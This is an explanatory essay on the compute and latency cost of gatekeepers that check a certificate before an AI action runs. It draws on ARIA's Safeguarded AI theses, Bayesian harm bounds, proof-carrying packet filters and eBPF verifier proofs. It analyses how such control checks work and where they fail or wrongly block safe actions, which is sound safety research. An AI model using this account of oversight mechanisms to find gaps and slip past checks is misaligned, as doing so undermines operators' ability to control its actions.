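# The compute and latency cost of certifying each AI action before execution

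## What a certificate is and where its cost arises

Some designs for safe AI let a system act only after a small trusted program has checked evidence that the action meets a written rule. Suppose an AI agent trades for a financial firm that limits how much capital any trade may use. Before an order goes to the market, it waits while a separate program confirms that its value is within the limit. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) describes such a system, built on Lean, a proof assistant whose small core (the kernel) checks formal proofs. The slow work of translating policies into formal statements and generating proofs happens in advance, while the firm configures the system, so only the kernel has to run once an order arrives. The paper claims a wait of less than a millisecond for a simple comparison of two numbers, and it concludes that formal verification no longer delays execution.

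That is believable for an inequality between two known numbers, but many rules that people would want to impose on a capable AI system don't take that form. For example, if the rule is that a change to a power grid's settings must not cause a blackout, a person or program must first find an argument that the change won't cause one, and the search may take hours or fail. The total delay depends on what evidence the rule requires and how many actions each piece of evidence covers.

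### Certifying algorithms

The basic vocabulary comes from the study of algorithms. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return evidence with every answer. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user usually cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted y. A certifying program also returns evidence w, which a second program reads along with x and y to accept or reject the output.

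The item w is the *certificate*, data delivered with an output or action that lets a simple program confirm a stated property of it. The user has to trust this program, called the *checker*. The *prover*, which searches for the certificate, can be a large and opaque program or an AI model, because the checker will reject a faulty certificate. The *specification* is the formal statement of the property, which defines what counts as acceptable. A component called a *gatekeeper* lets an AI system or action through only if the checker accepts the required certificate. The British research programme Safeguarded AI builds on this idea.

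McConnell and colleagues introduce the method with a small problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. It is bipartite if one can colour every vertex red or green so that each edge joins a red vertex to a green one. A square is bipartite and a triangle is not. An ordinary program for this problem returns only "yes" or "no", and the user must trust it. A certifying program returns the two-colouring along with a "yes". Along with a "no", it returns an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of edges. The loop proves the answer because colours must alternate along it, and after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours.

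Producing either certificate takes little more than the ordinary algorithm. For a connected graph the program goes as follows:

1. It colours one starting vertex red.
2. It takes a coloured vertex that it has not yet dealt with, gives each uncoloured neighbour the other colour, and records which vertex that neighbour got its colour from. It repeats this until no vertex is left.
3. It looks at every edge. If the two ends always differ, it returns the colouring.
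4. If some edge has two ends of the same colour, it follows the records back from both ends. The two paths have an even combined length, since the ends share a colour, and the edge itself makes the loop odd.

*Graph colouring algorithms* (2015) gives a version that stops tracing where the two paths first meet. It uses a basic graph traversal, which takes time proportional to n + m for n vertices and m edges. Checking is also linear and much simpler. For a colouring, the checker looks at each edge once; for an odd cycle, it confirms that the listed edges exist, form a closed loop and are odd in number. The user only needs to see why this particular cycle proves the graph is not bipartite, and does not need to know the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle.

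A certificate w for input x and output y is checked with a test W(x, y, w) that holds only if y is a correct output for x. McConnell and colleagues add two informal demands: W must be trivial to decide, and there must be a simple proof that W implies correctness. The first demand keeps the checker from just solving the original problem again. The second is needed because a program could otherwise output the complete record of its own computation as the certificate, and the user would still have to prove the program correct.

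These demands keep the trusted part small. In LEDA, a library of algorithms, the program for finding a maximum matching in a graph has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The program for testing whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings has 900 lines, and its checker has 130. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) also calls for two formal proofs about a checker, one that an accepted certificate implies a correct output and another that the checker's code carries out the test correctly. *Provably safe systems* (2023) applies the same division of labour to advanced AI. A powerful model would discover the proof, and people would only need to understand a verifier of perhaps a few hundred lines. McConnell and colleagues warn that an untrusted program could tamper with the input, so the checker needs a protected copy. Similarly, an agent's gatekeeper must release exactly the action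 that the checker examined.

### What a certificate can establish

An accepted certificate in this sense covers a single case. The checker's acceptance shows only that the bipartiteness program gave the right answer for this graph, and the program may still be full of bugs. A gatekeeper that works this way requires new evidence for each action, so the prover must repeat its work every time.

A proof about a whole controller (the program that chooses the actions) has a much larger scope, because it must show that every output will be acceptable on every permitted input. Testing cannot show this. As Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, one working exploit proves a program unsafe, but the statement that no exploit exists covers all inputs, so only a proof can establish it, not a finite list of passed tests. Such a proof may take a great deal of work to find, but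 the prover has to find it only once for as long as the controller, the specification and the assumptions stay the same. McConnell and colleagues show that if a program has a formal proof of correctness, then the program text, the proof and a record of one run together certify the output of that run. They concede that this is not a practical method, since people turn to certifying programs precisely when a full correctness proof is out of reach.

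A certificate can also establish where an output came from. *Sable* (2026) defines this claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, F is the model's computation, x is the prompt, r is a random seed that the server did not choose, and W is the model's weights, which a public cryptographic commitment has fixed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes why such certificates are needed: the tokens that a service returns do not identify the computation behind them. But a provenance certificate does not show that y is acceptable, since a harmful instruction can provably come from the model that the operator advertised. Likewise, a proof that a trade stays under its capital limit does not show which model proposed the trade. Because these certificates prove different things, the compute and latency that one kind requires are no guide to what another requires.

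### Finding, checking and spreading the cost

Each certificate has a *generation time* g, which the prover needs to find it, and a *checking time* c, which the checker needs to accept or reject it. Finding the action is a separate task, which an AI system has to perform with or without a gatekeeper. McConnell and colleagues illustrate the difference between finding and certifying with a shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. A heuristic found the route, but to certify that no shorter one exists, researchers had to divide all possible routes into groups and compute a lower bound on the length for each group.

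*Provably safe systems* states that discovering a proof is much harder than verifying it, and cryptographic proofs show the same difference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference of the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify it, a ratio of about 165 to 1.

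Yet designers have to work out fast checking case by case. In the survey by McConnell and colleagues, checking adds negligible time for bipartiteness, but certification multiplies the running time of the planar-drawing test by a factor between 2 and 10. For testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, the best certifying algorithm known in 2010 took time quadratic in the number of vertices, while ordinary algorithms were linear. Sometimes the obvious checker is even slower than the prover. For chordal graphs (graphs in which every cycle of four or more vertices has a shortcut), the obvious checker may examine the same edge many times, and one that postpones its tests is needed to get back to linear time. A certificate can also be too long. A proof that a logical formula has no solution may grow exponentially with the formula, even if each step is easy to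 check.

What rescues many expensive certificates is *amortisation*, the spreading of the cost of one certificate over the many actions that it covers. If a certificate costs G to generate and covers N actions, and the checker runs once per action, the cost per action is

G/N + c.

With a new certificate for every action, N is 1 and the sum is g + c. Suppose instead that one certificate covers many actions, its proof takes ten hours (36,000 seconds) on one processor, and each action needs a one-millisecond check. The average time per action is then about 36 seconds over a thousand actions and 0.037 seconds over a million. As N grows further, a faster checker eventually matters more than a faster prover. But N is limited, because it counts only the actions that occur before a new software version, a revised policy or a changed environment makes the certificate obsolete.

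*Seal, Then Sample* reports that doubling the context from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time for TinyLlama, a small language model, only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of that time comes from the model's weights rather than the tokens. One proof can therefore cover many requests, and the proving time per request falls as the batch grows. If a single check also covers the whole batch, c falls along with G.

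### Latency and compute

The formula gives an average amount of work, not the *latency*, which is the time a particular action has to wait. *Compute* is the amount of hardware that certification keeps busy. An action waits only for c if the prover has finished in advance, as in the trading system, and for g + c if the prover starts when the agent proposes the action. Batching saves compute because each request's share is only G/N, but it can increase latency because an early request must wait for the batch to fill and then for the entire proof.

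A check can use a lot of compute while adding little latency, or the reverse. An agent that submits a thousand actions a second, each with a five-millisecond check, keeps five processor cores constantly busy, though no action need wait longer than five milliseconds. An agent that submits one action a day and waits ten minutes for a proof uses hardly any hardware, but that delay is far too long for steering a car. Measurements therefore have to report both compute and latency. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) does so for a system that certifies whether an agent's action was authorised and its record intact. It reports about 2.7 milliseconds of added time on a minimal task and 4.4% overhead when many tasks run concurrently. These figures come from the company's own preliminary prototype on a single machine.

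Whether a delay matters depends on the *deadline*, the latest moment at which an action is still useful or safe. A system also needs a *fallback*, which is what it does if the checker hasn't accepted a certificate by the deadline. It might cancel the order or leave the grid's settings unchanged.

Requiring an answer before execution can increase the computation needed for checking. McConnell and colleagues prove this for the priority queue, a data structure that stores items and returns the smallest on request. If a checker may report errors late, it adds only a constant amount of work per operation, averaged over a long run. Catching every error immediately takes work that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, which is as much as running the queue itself. The theorem covers only this data structure, but it identifies a saving that a gatekeeper must give up whenever an action is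 irreversible, because late detection is then of little use.

### What follows from refusal and from acceptance

When the checker rejects a certificate, either the output is wrong or only the certificate is. An observer can conclude even less when no certificate arrives. McConnell and colleagues describe a naive program that tries random assignments until one satisfies a given logical formula. If the formula has no solution, the program runs forever. An observer who stops it at a deadline cannot tell whether the formula has no solution or the program just hasn't found one yet.

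Kang and Kim prove a general version. They consider any loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a verifier tests them, up to a fixed budget. The loop can be wrong only when it answers "no", because every "yes" rests on a valid candidate. If the underlying question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case, the loop answers "no" to infinitely many problems that do have a solution, however good the proposer is. A better model finds more certificates within the budget, but its "no" still can't be trusted in every case. In a gatekeeper, such an error is a *false block*, the refusal of an acceptable action because the prover found no certificate for it or the checker accepted none. Some specifications avoid this problem. Where a known bound limits the search, an exhausted search is conclusive, and a rule that compares a trade with a limit always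 has a definite answer. Much of the loss from false blocks therefore depends on how the specification is written.

A checker can accept a wrong output if the specification is incomplete. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting checker that confirms only that the output list is in order. It would accept a list of the same number repeated, because it doesn't check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Writing checkers also exposed hidden assumptions in LEDA's specifications. For example, one early routine worked only for graphs without isolated vertices.

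When an action affects the physical or economic world, the formal statement may also not match what it describes. The kernel can confirm that a trade's recorded value is below the limit, but if the price feed is an hour old, that value is out of date. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what Lean's kernel has checked from the transfer of that result to a deployed system, which needs explicit assumptions of its own. *PerMIT* (2026), on protecting the memory of language-model agents, makes the same reservation about its machine-checked theorems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines the guarantee as the system satisfying the specification *with respect to a world model*, a formal description of how the environment behaves.

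That model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also overapproximate, meaning that it allows for more outcomes than can really occur. This makes an accepted certificate more robust to errors in the model. However, the prover must also rule out the additional outcomes, which can lengthen the search, and some acceptable actions will fail certification only because of outcomes that cannot occur.

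## The gatekeeper of the UK Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder of the British government, started Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that AI can run power grids and other critical systems under mathematical guarantees. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) calls the central safeguard a gatekeeper. In the main design, inspection happens once, before deployment. The thesis presents certifying each action only as an alternative, which requires a very fast verifier.

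### One certificate for a whole controller

Because tests cover only finitely many cases, Dalrymple wants a guarantee that covers a whole family I of plausible initial conditions in the place where the system will run. For a grid controller, one such condition C might be a cold, windless evening with a large power station out of service. The operator may deploy the system only if

for every C in I: P(unsafe trajectory, starting from C) ≤ p%.

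A trajectory is the whole course of events after the start, including every action the system takes. The limit applies to each condition separately, so good performance on mild days cannot make up for a high risk on the cold evening.

The route to such a guarantee has six steps:

1. Domain experts, helped by fine-tuned frontier models (the most capable general AI models of the day), write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. People audit every change to it, much as programmers review code.
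2. Stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risk, and their conclusions become a quantitative specification. One example in the thesis limits to 1 in 10,000 the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. A training loop adapts a frontier model into a neural network that is easier to verify.
4. Another frontier model searches for a proof that this network meets the condition.
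5. A checker, whose own code someone has formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
6. If the checker accepts, the operator deploys the network.

No action has to wait in this scheme. Even the checker runs only once, so the average work per action is (G + c)/N, where N is the number of actions the controller takes while the certificate remains valid. But G covers more than the one successful search. When the verifier finds conditions under which the network fails, the training loop can use them as extra examples, and the prover then has to start again on the retrained network. The prover may run on many networks that nobody deploys, and human audits add to the total work.

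The choice of world model also affects G. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from black-box simulators up to verified abstractions of the laws of physics, and warns that the latter have immense computational complexity. People are hard to model at any level. One solution is to describe a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, but then the prover must show that the system is safe for each of them.

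N is also limited. Dalrymple mentions that grid models need updating as households install solar panels. If the new panels create conditions outside the family I, the old certificate doesn't cover them. A broader family would keep the certificate valid for longer but would make the proof harder.

If the world model might be wrong, even a valid certificate provides a weaker guarantee as the number of steps grows. In an example from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the model errs with probability at most ε per step, so a policy with a proof should satisfy its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.00001 and 100,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%, and a faster prover can't raise it.

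### A verifier that runs alongside the controller

The alternative in the first thesis is runtime verification, in which a verifier in the deployed system checks each action as it comes up, so nobody has to certify the neural network as a whole. Dalrymple cites a design in which the verifier must confirm before every action that a backup controller could still make the system safe afterwards. If this confirmation fails or comes too late, the backup takes over.

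A runtime verifier needs to consider only the system's present state and those that might soon follow. Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes this as especially useful where checking all possible cases in advance would take exponential computation. For instance, a network with 50 on-off switches has over a quadrillion possible settings. The drawback is that the verifier must do its work after an action is proposed and before it is executed.

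Dalrymple discusses probabilistic shields, which use a verifier during training as well. In the first version of the thesis, this verifier would have to be sound, fast enough for real time, and differentiable so that the training procedure can compute in which direction to adjust the network. He thinks this combination may be intractable for any nontrivial world model, though he would welcome a breakthrough.

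The first thesis therefore doesn't emphasise certificates at inference time, when a trained model produces its outputs. Its workflow diagram shows the checker before deployment and nothing between the deployed system and its environment. The tools would still allow finer-grained use. Dalrymple also wants AI systems to submit their outputs to the checker and revise them until it accepts them, and the revised *Safeguarded AI* lists verifying "a given action or plan" as an explicit objective.

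The revision also allows weaker evidence. A runtime verifier may rely on estimated probabilities, and a certificate may be the trace of a randomised calculation. A program checks the trace by confirming that the random numbers match a verifiable public source and that the recorded steps are valid. Dalrymple's version avoids the objection that McConnell and colleagues raised to execution records, because it requires a proof that the algorithm is correct, at least approximately or in the limit of unlimited computation. But a trace can be long, and checking it may take far more work than checking an odd cycle in a graph.

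### How long a decision may take

Dalrymple names four areas for a possible early demonstration: supply chains, clinical trials, electricity grid balancing, and the allocation of beams and subchannels in 5G mobile networks. He gives no decision deadlines for them. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates from general engineering practice, not programme targets.

| Area | Decision | Time available |
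|---|---|---|
| 5G network | Assign radio resources for the next slot | 1 millisecond or less |
| Electricity grid | Respond to the sudden loss of a power station | About a second |
| Electricity grid | Adjust generation to expected demand | Minutes to half an hour |
| Supply chain | Reorder stock or plan deliveries | Hours to days |
| Clinical trial | Fix the design or revise it after interim results | Weeks to months |

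The longest of these budgets is more than a billion times the shortest. A prover that needs ten minutes per certificate could attempt to certify a trial's design over 4,000 times in a month, but a 5G network would go through 600,000 one-millisecond slots while waiting for one certificate.

Deadlines also differ within one area. Dalrymple's list of energy applications runs from real-time power dispatch to long-term planning of transmission lines, and his telecommunications list has a similar range. Certifying every decision might be practical for the planner of a new line but not for the controller that keeps existing lines stable. Certifying the controller before deployment is attractive because that proof has no millisecond deadline.

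A slow decision can still be hard to certify. Dalrymple looks for applications where the science is well understood and the main difficulty is the number of components. He imagines a series of increasingly large problems, from one that is almost trivial to one that is impractical today but would be a "game-changer" if solved. The deadline may stay the same as the problem grows, so a prover that is fast enough for a small network might be too slow for a national one.

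One of the funded projects, SAGEflex, involves systems of this size. It aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. The university says industry has not yet adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team plans to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform.

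If a million devices each made one decision every half-hour, the system would have to certify about 556 decisions a second. If each check took five milliseconds, three processor cores would be enough. If a prover also needed ten seconds of processor time to produce each certificate, it would occupy more than 5,500 cores. Certifying each decision separately might still not protect the grid, because charging every car in a street at once can overload the local line even if charging any one of them is harmless. A specification that protects the line has to take account of all the devices connected to it.

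### Bounding the risk without a proof

If a proof would take too long, a gatekeeper could instead estimate the risk of each action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts some estimates as guarantees, if they converge on an upper bound as computation increases. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops bounds for this purpose. Its gatekeeper rejects an action if the probability of harm in the present context might exceed a threshold.

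The true probability is unknown because it depends on how the world works. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee in which every member has a different theory of the world and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its predictions, the other members could outvote the correct one. Always adopting the most alarming prediction is safe, but it lets one member with an absurd theory block everything. The method therefore uses the most alarming prediction among only those theories that are plausible enough given the data.

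It works as follows. Each theory has a posterior probability, which is its probability after all observations so far. The gatekeeper sorts the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. It then computes

bound(a) = the largest P(harm | action a, theory i) over all theories i that it has kept.

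Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they predict a 0.1%, 4% and 3% chance of harm from an action, respectively. With α = 0.15, the gatekeeper keeps only the first two theories. The bound is 4%, so a gatekeeper with a 2% threshold blocks the action, although the weighted average of all three predictions is about 1.2%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory (its probability before any observations), then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true risk, for any action at any time. The theorem holds even when observations depend on each other, as they do when an agent's actions determine what it sees. But it requires the true theory to be among the candidates. For independent observations, a simpler bound uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability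 and predicted harm. This bound becomes valid once there is enough data, but its theorem does not specify how much.

Before each decision, the gatekeeper must update the posterior probabilities, choose which theories to keep, compute each one's prediction for every candidate action, and take the maximum. This is easy in the paper's experiment, where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on ten unknown bits. There are 1,024 theories and at most 10,240 predictions per decision. With a hundred bits there would be more than 10^30 theories, too many for any computer to go through.

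Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network in advance to approximate the probabilities, a form of amortisation that would let it answer quickly at run time. They leave the efficient search for a cautious theory as an open problem, and they warn that approximating the set of kept theories is much harder than approximating the probabilities alone. The network may also make mistakes that the agent learns to exploit. Its output is not a certificate in the sense used so far, because a simple checker can't use it to confirm that the network hasn't overlooked a plausible and alarming theory, so the user has to trust the network.

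The experiment also shows how much reward an agent can lose when its gatekeeper is cautious. A reward above a certain limit counts as an explosion and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 decisions. Over 10,000 episodes, a gatekeeper with α near zero blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α near one, the gatekeeper rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The theorem applies only when α is near zero. Since all 1,024 theories start equally probable, 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In this example, the formal guarantee therefore comes with a very high rate of false blocks.

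A limit on the risk of each action is also much weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole trajectory. Bengio and colleagues tested a gatekeeper that knew the true probability of harm, and with a threshold of 10% per action the agent still exploded often. They calculate that 25 actions with a risk of 10% each would lead to an explosion in about 93% of episodes. If each of n actions has a risk of at most q, the total risk is at most nq. To keep the total below 1% over a million actions by this rule, q must be no more than one in a hundred million, and the estimates must be reliable at that level. A runtime gatekeeper therefore needs a stricter threshold the longer the system runs to meet the programme's p% condition.

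### How much value a gatekeeper may give up

Some of AI's potential value is lost whenever a gatekeeper blocks a safe action or is too slow for an application. Dalrymple reports a common view that quantitative guarantees either won't work or would take too long and provide too little value compared with using frontier models directly. His own target allows for large losses, since AI under guarantees should yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. He also wants the risk from rogue AI systems to fall enough to lift the restriction in less than 15 years.

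These targets go with a simple model of two rival developers, each of whom chooses a safe or a mainstream design. Dalrymple assumes that a mainstream design has a 50% chance of an accident that destroys all value, against 0.6% for a safe one, and that a safe developer has only a 5% chance of winning a race against a mainstream rival. The safe design earns a share s of normal profit for T years and the full amount afterwards. With future profits discounted by a factor γ = 1/1.0533 per year, its value relative to a mainstream design that causes no accident is

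v = s(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

For s = 16.9% and T = 10, v is about 66%. If the rival chooses the safe design, a developer expects a payoff of 0.66 from the safe design and 0.51 from the mainstream one. If the rival chooses the mainstream design, the payoffs are 0.08 from the safe design and 0.28 from the mainstream one. Each developer therefore prefers the safe design only if the other chooses it too.

The 5% figure can be tested under the same assumptions. Mutual restraint is stable only if v is above roughly 0.505. A safe design that earns nothing for T years meets this condition if T is below about 13, and one that earns 5% meets it if T is below about 14. In this model, the length of the restriction therefore matters far more than whether the share is zero or 5%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of an accident.

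The target also can't be converted into a latency limit. A checker that adds 10% to the computing bill probably causes only a small loss of value, but if certificates for a task always miss the deadline, the whole value of using AI for it may be lost, unless someone can certify the controller in advance. For its first demonstration, the programme set the more practical standard that a system with guarantees should beat existing operations in both performance and robustness.

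### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA has since moved away from building a complete gatekeeper. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the selection of a team for specialised machine learning shortly before applications closed. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without the programme's help.

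Nora Ammann succeeded him as programme director, and a new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18 million intended for this machine-learning work went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

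Speed is an explicit requirement for the new tools. Ammann wants many checks to run in parallel and close to the AI model, perhaps on the same machines, so that no single checking process holds up the rest. After a change, the system should check only what is new instead of its whole store of proofs. The aim is to let AI agents propose a proof, see it fail and try again at their own pace. Checking time therefore adds to generation time. A search that makes 10,000 attempts in sequence spends about 17 minutes waiting if each verdict takes a tenth of a second, compared with ten seconds if each takes a millisecond. A checker this fast would also help a runtime gatekeeper, but its purpose in the thesis is to speed up the production of verified systems.

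For physical systems under neural control, Ammann doubts that a conventional proof will always be feasible. She favours neural certificates, which a training process finds and a checker can validate with far less computation. The classic model for them is the Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a number similar to its energy. If the number falls with every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable, and the checker can confirm this without simulating every possible future. Such a certificate again covers a whole controller. Ammann also allows for checks during operation, in systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

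Only applications could provide measurements of how such a system performs in practice, and the programme has narrowed its plans for them. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency dropped a planned second call for physical applications but is letting the existing projects finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Neither thesis gives a measured time for finding or checking a certificate. Nor does the University of Oxford's announcement of SAGEflex or ARIA's summary of a supply-chain project, which describes interviews with more than 80 professionals and a set of mathematical models.

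In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. A proof about the firewall's code would apply to every packet that passes through it, so no packet would have to wait for its own certificate.

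## Packet filters and kernel extensions delivered with proofs

The idea of proving code safe once, instead of certifying each packet separately, dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied it to packet filters, small programs that decide which packets arriving from a network an application should receive. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). But a faulty filter there could overwrite any data in memory, so running somebody else's code in the kernel is risky without evidence that it is safe. Under Necula and Lee's method, *proof-carrying code*, the supplier of a program must include a formal proof that it is safe. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the program, and then runs the program without further checks.

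### From a program to a formula

The operating system's designer first publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the program, such as which memory addresses the program may read. It also contains axioms for proofs and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, its *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program is safe.

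Necula and Lee define a safe program using an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. Unlike the real one, the imaginary processor checks every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. A program is safe if it never gets stuck there. The real processor can run a program proved safe at full speed, with the same result.

In a small example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user's process has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. A process may install a program that reads its own entry, but the program may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the program with the address r of the tag, and the data word is at r + 8. A program of seven instructions adds one to the data word where the policy permits it. Its verification condition is, in simplified form:

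for every r and every content of memory, the precondition implies that r and r + 8 are readable and that, if the tag is not 0, r + 8 is writable.

The procedure builds this formula by working backwards through the program. At each instruction that reads or writes memory, it adds the requirement that the address be readable or writable. At a branch, it keeps the requirements of both paths, each under the condition that leads to it. At an addition, it replaces the destination register's name with the sum, so the final formula refers only to initial values. One pass is enough if the program never jumps backwards.

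When the program arrives, the kernel computes a formula, called the verification condition, from the code itself and checks that the enclosed proof proves it. If an attacker changes the code, the formula usually changes too, and the old proof no longer matches it. Any changed program that still passes is also safe. The proof checker is about five pages of C code and takes 1.4 milliseconds on the example.

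### When the check pays for itself

The policy for packet filters lets a program read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All jumps must go forwards, so every filter terminates. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175-megahertz machine.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Program with proof | Checking time |
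|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. Necula and Lee call their theorem prover a toy. When the prover could not proceed, a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic, which it then stored for later use.

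An experiment compared the proof-carrying filters with three other ways to run untrusted code, using a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. Software fault isolation (SFI) inserts such checks into the machine code. The third method uses filters written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3, whose compiler adds checks where it cannot rule out an error. The proof-carrying filters were the fastest on every test, about ten times as fast as BPF and about 25% faster than SFI.

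But the kernel must spend 1.71 milliseconds checking the proof of Filter 4 before the filter can handle its first packet. If an alternative takes d milliseconds longer per packet, the filter makes up this time after 1.71/d packets. Necula and Lee give this break-even point for each alternative, and dividing 1.71 by it gives d. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 1,000 packets correspond to about one second of traffic. Their break-even figures leave out the time to find the proof, so the last column below adds 10 seconds for it, assuming the prover and the kernel run on equally fast machines.

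| Alternative | Saving per packet | Break-even, check only | Break-even, search and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPF | 1.4 µs | 1,200 packets (1.2 seconds) | 7 million packets (2 hours) |
| Modula-3 | 0.16 µs | 10,500 packets (10.5 seconds) | 61 million packets (17 hours) |
| SFI | 0.06 µs | 28,000 packets (28 seconds) | 164 million packets (46 hours) |

A filter that runs for months easily makes up for all the time spent on its proof, and if many machines install the same filter, they can share one proof search. For a filter needed only for an afternoon, software fault isolation (SFI) would take less time overall, because its checks add so little that a proof can't save much. However, SFI gives a slightly different guarantee. In this experiment, it let a filter read a whole 2,048-byte block of memory, even if the packet was shorter.

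This depends on the certificate covering a program, so that the kernel can check the proof once and then run the program repeatedly without checking it again. If the kernel had to check a new proof of the same size for each packet, 1,000 packets a second would require 1.71 seconds of checking every second, more than the processor could do.

The guarantee is narrow because the policy puts no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that discards every packet would pass. Necula and Lee note that their framework can express richer policies, such as requiring a program to release any lock it acquires. They also considered digital signatures, which would probably be faster to create and check but only show who produced the code.

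Loops were the main obstacle to finding proofs automatically. To prove something about a loop, the prover needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Necula and Lee had to write their invariants by hand. For a 39-instruction checksum routine, the program and its proof took up 1,610 bytes and the check took 3.6 milliseconds, so the loop made checking only a little slower. In principle, proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially if it has many branches in a row. A programmer can avoid a hard proof by adding a run-time check at the difficult point, which makes every run somewhat slower.

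### Proofs for the Linux kernel

Linux now lets applications install programs in the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. These programs are written for eBPF, an extended form of the Berkeley Packet Filter, and arrive without a proof, so a kernel component called the verifier has to establish that each one uses memory safely and terminates. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, describes how the verifier follows the possible paths through a program and records which values each register might hold. It merges similar cases and goes through loops repeatedly, within strict limits on time and memory. Because the kernel both finds and checks the argument for safety, it doesn't need to trust any outside program, but it rejects any eBPF program that the verifier can't show to be safe.

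This leads to false blocks. In an example from *Keel* (2026), a program writes two pieces of data into a space of 800 bytes. The second piece starts where the first one ends and can fill at most the remaining space, so its starting position and maximum size always add up to 800. If the verifier retains only the range of each number, 0 to 800, and not this relation between them, it has to allow for a write that ends far outside the space, and it rejects a safe program. A more powerful analysis would solve the problem, but *Keel* calls it impractical inside the kernel because it would take too long and add too much code.

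In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su propose keeping the verifier and adding proofs only where it fails. Sun's proposal to the Linux developers, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025), explains the design. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it retraces the current path and records the exact calculations that led to the problem. From these it derives a condition that, if true, would allow it to continue. It then pauses and passes the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where cvc5, a solver for logical formulas, searches for a proof. The kernel checks the proof and resumes its analysis.

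Sun's example involves a path that no execution can take. The program turns a random number into either 0 or −134, then tests whether the result is −136. The existing verifier approximates the result after every step, so it can't exclude −136. It follows the impossible path, finds an error there and rejects the program. With the new system, the kernel requests a proof that the path is impossible. The kernel analyses only ten instructions in the whole program, but this proof has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes, about 17 times the size of Necula and Lee's largest filter together with its proof. A program's length is therefore a poor guide to the size of the proofs it may need.

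Sun tested the system on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, and the kernel could accept 403 of them, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the checker needed less than about three seconds for the largest. The checker reads a proof once, in order, and checks each step against a fixed set of 50 rules. It has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver, which users don't have to trust.

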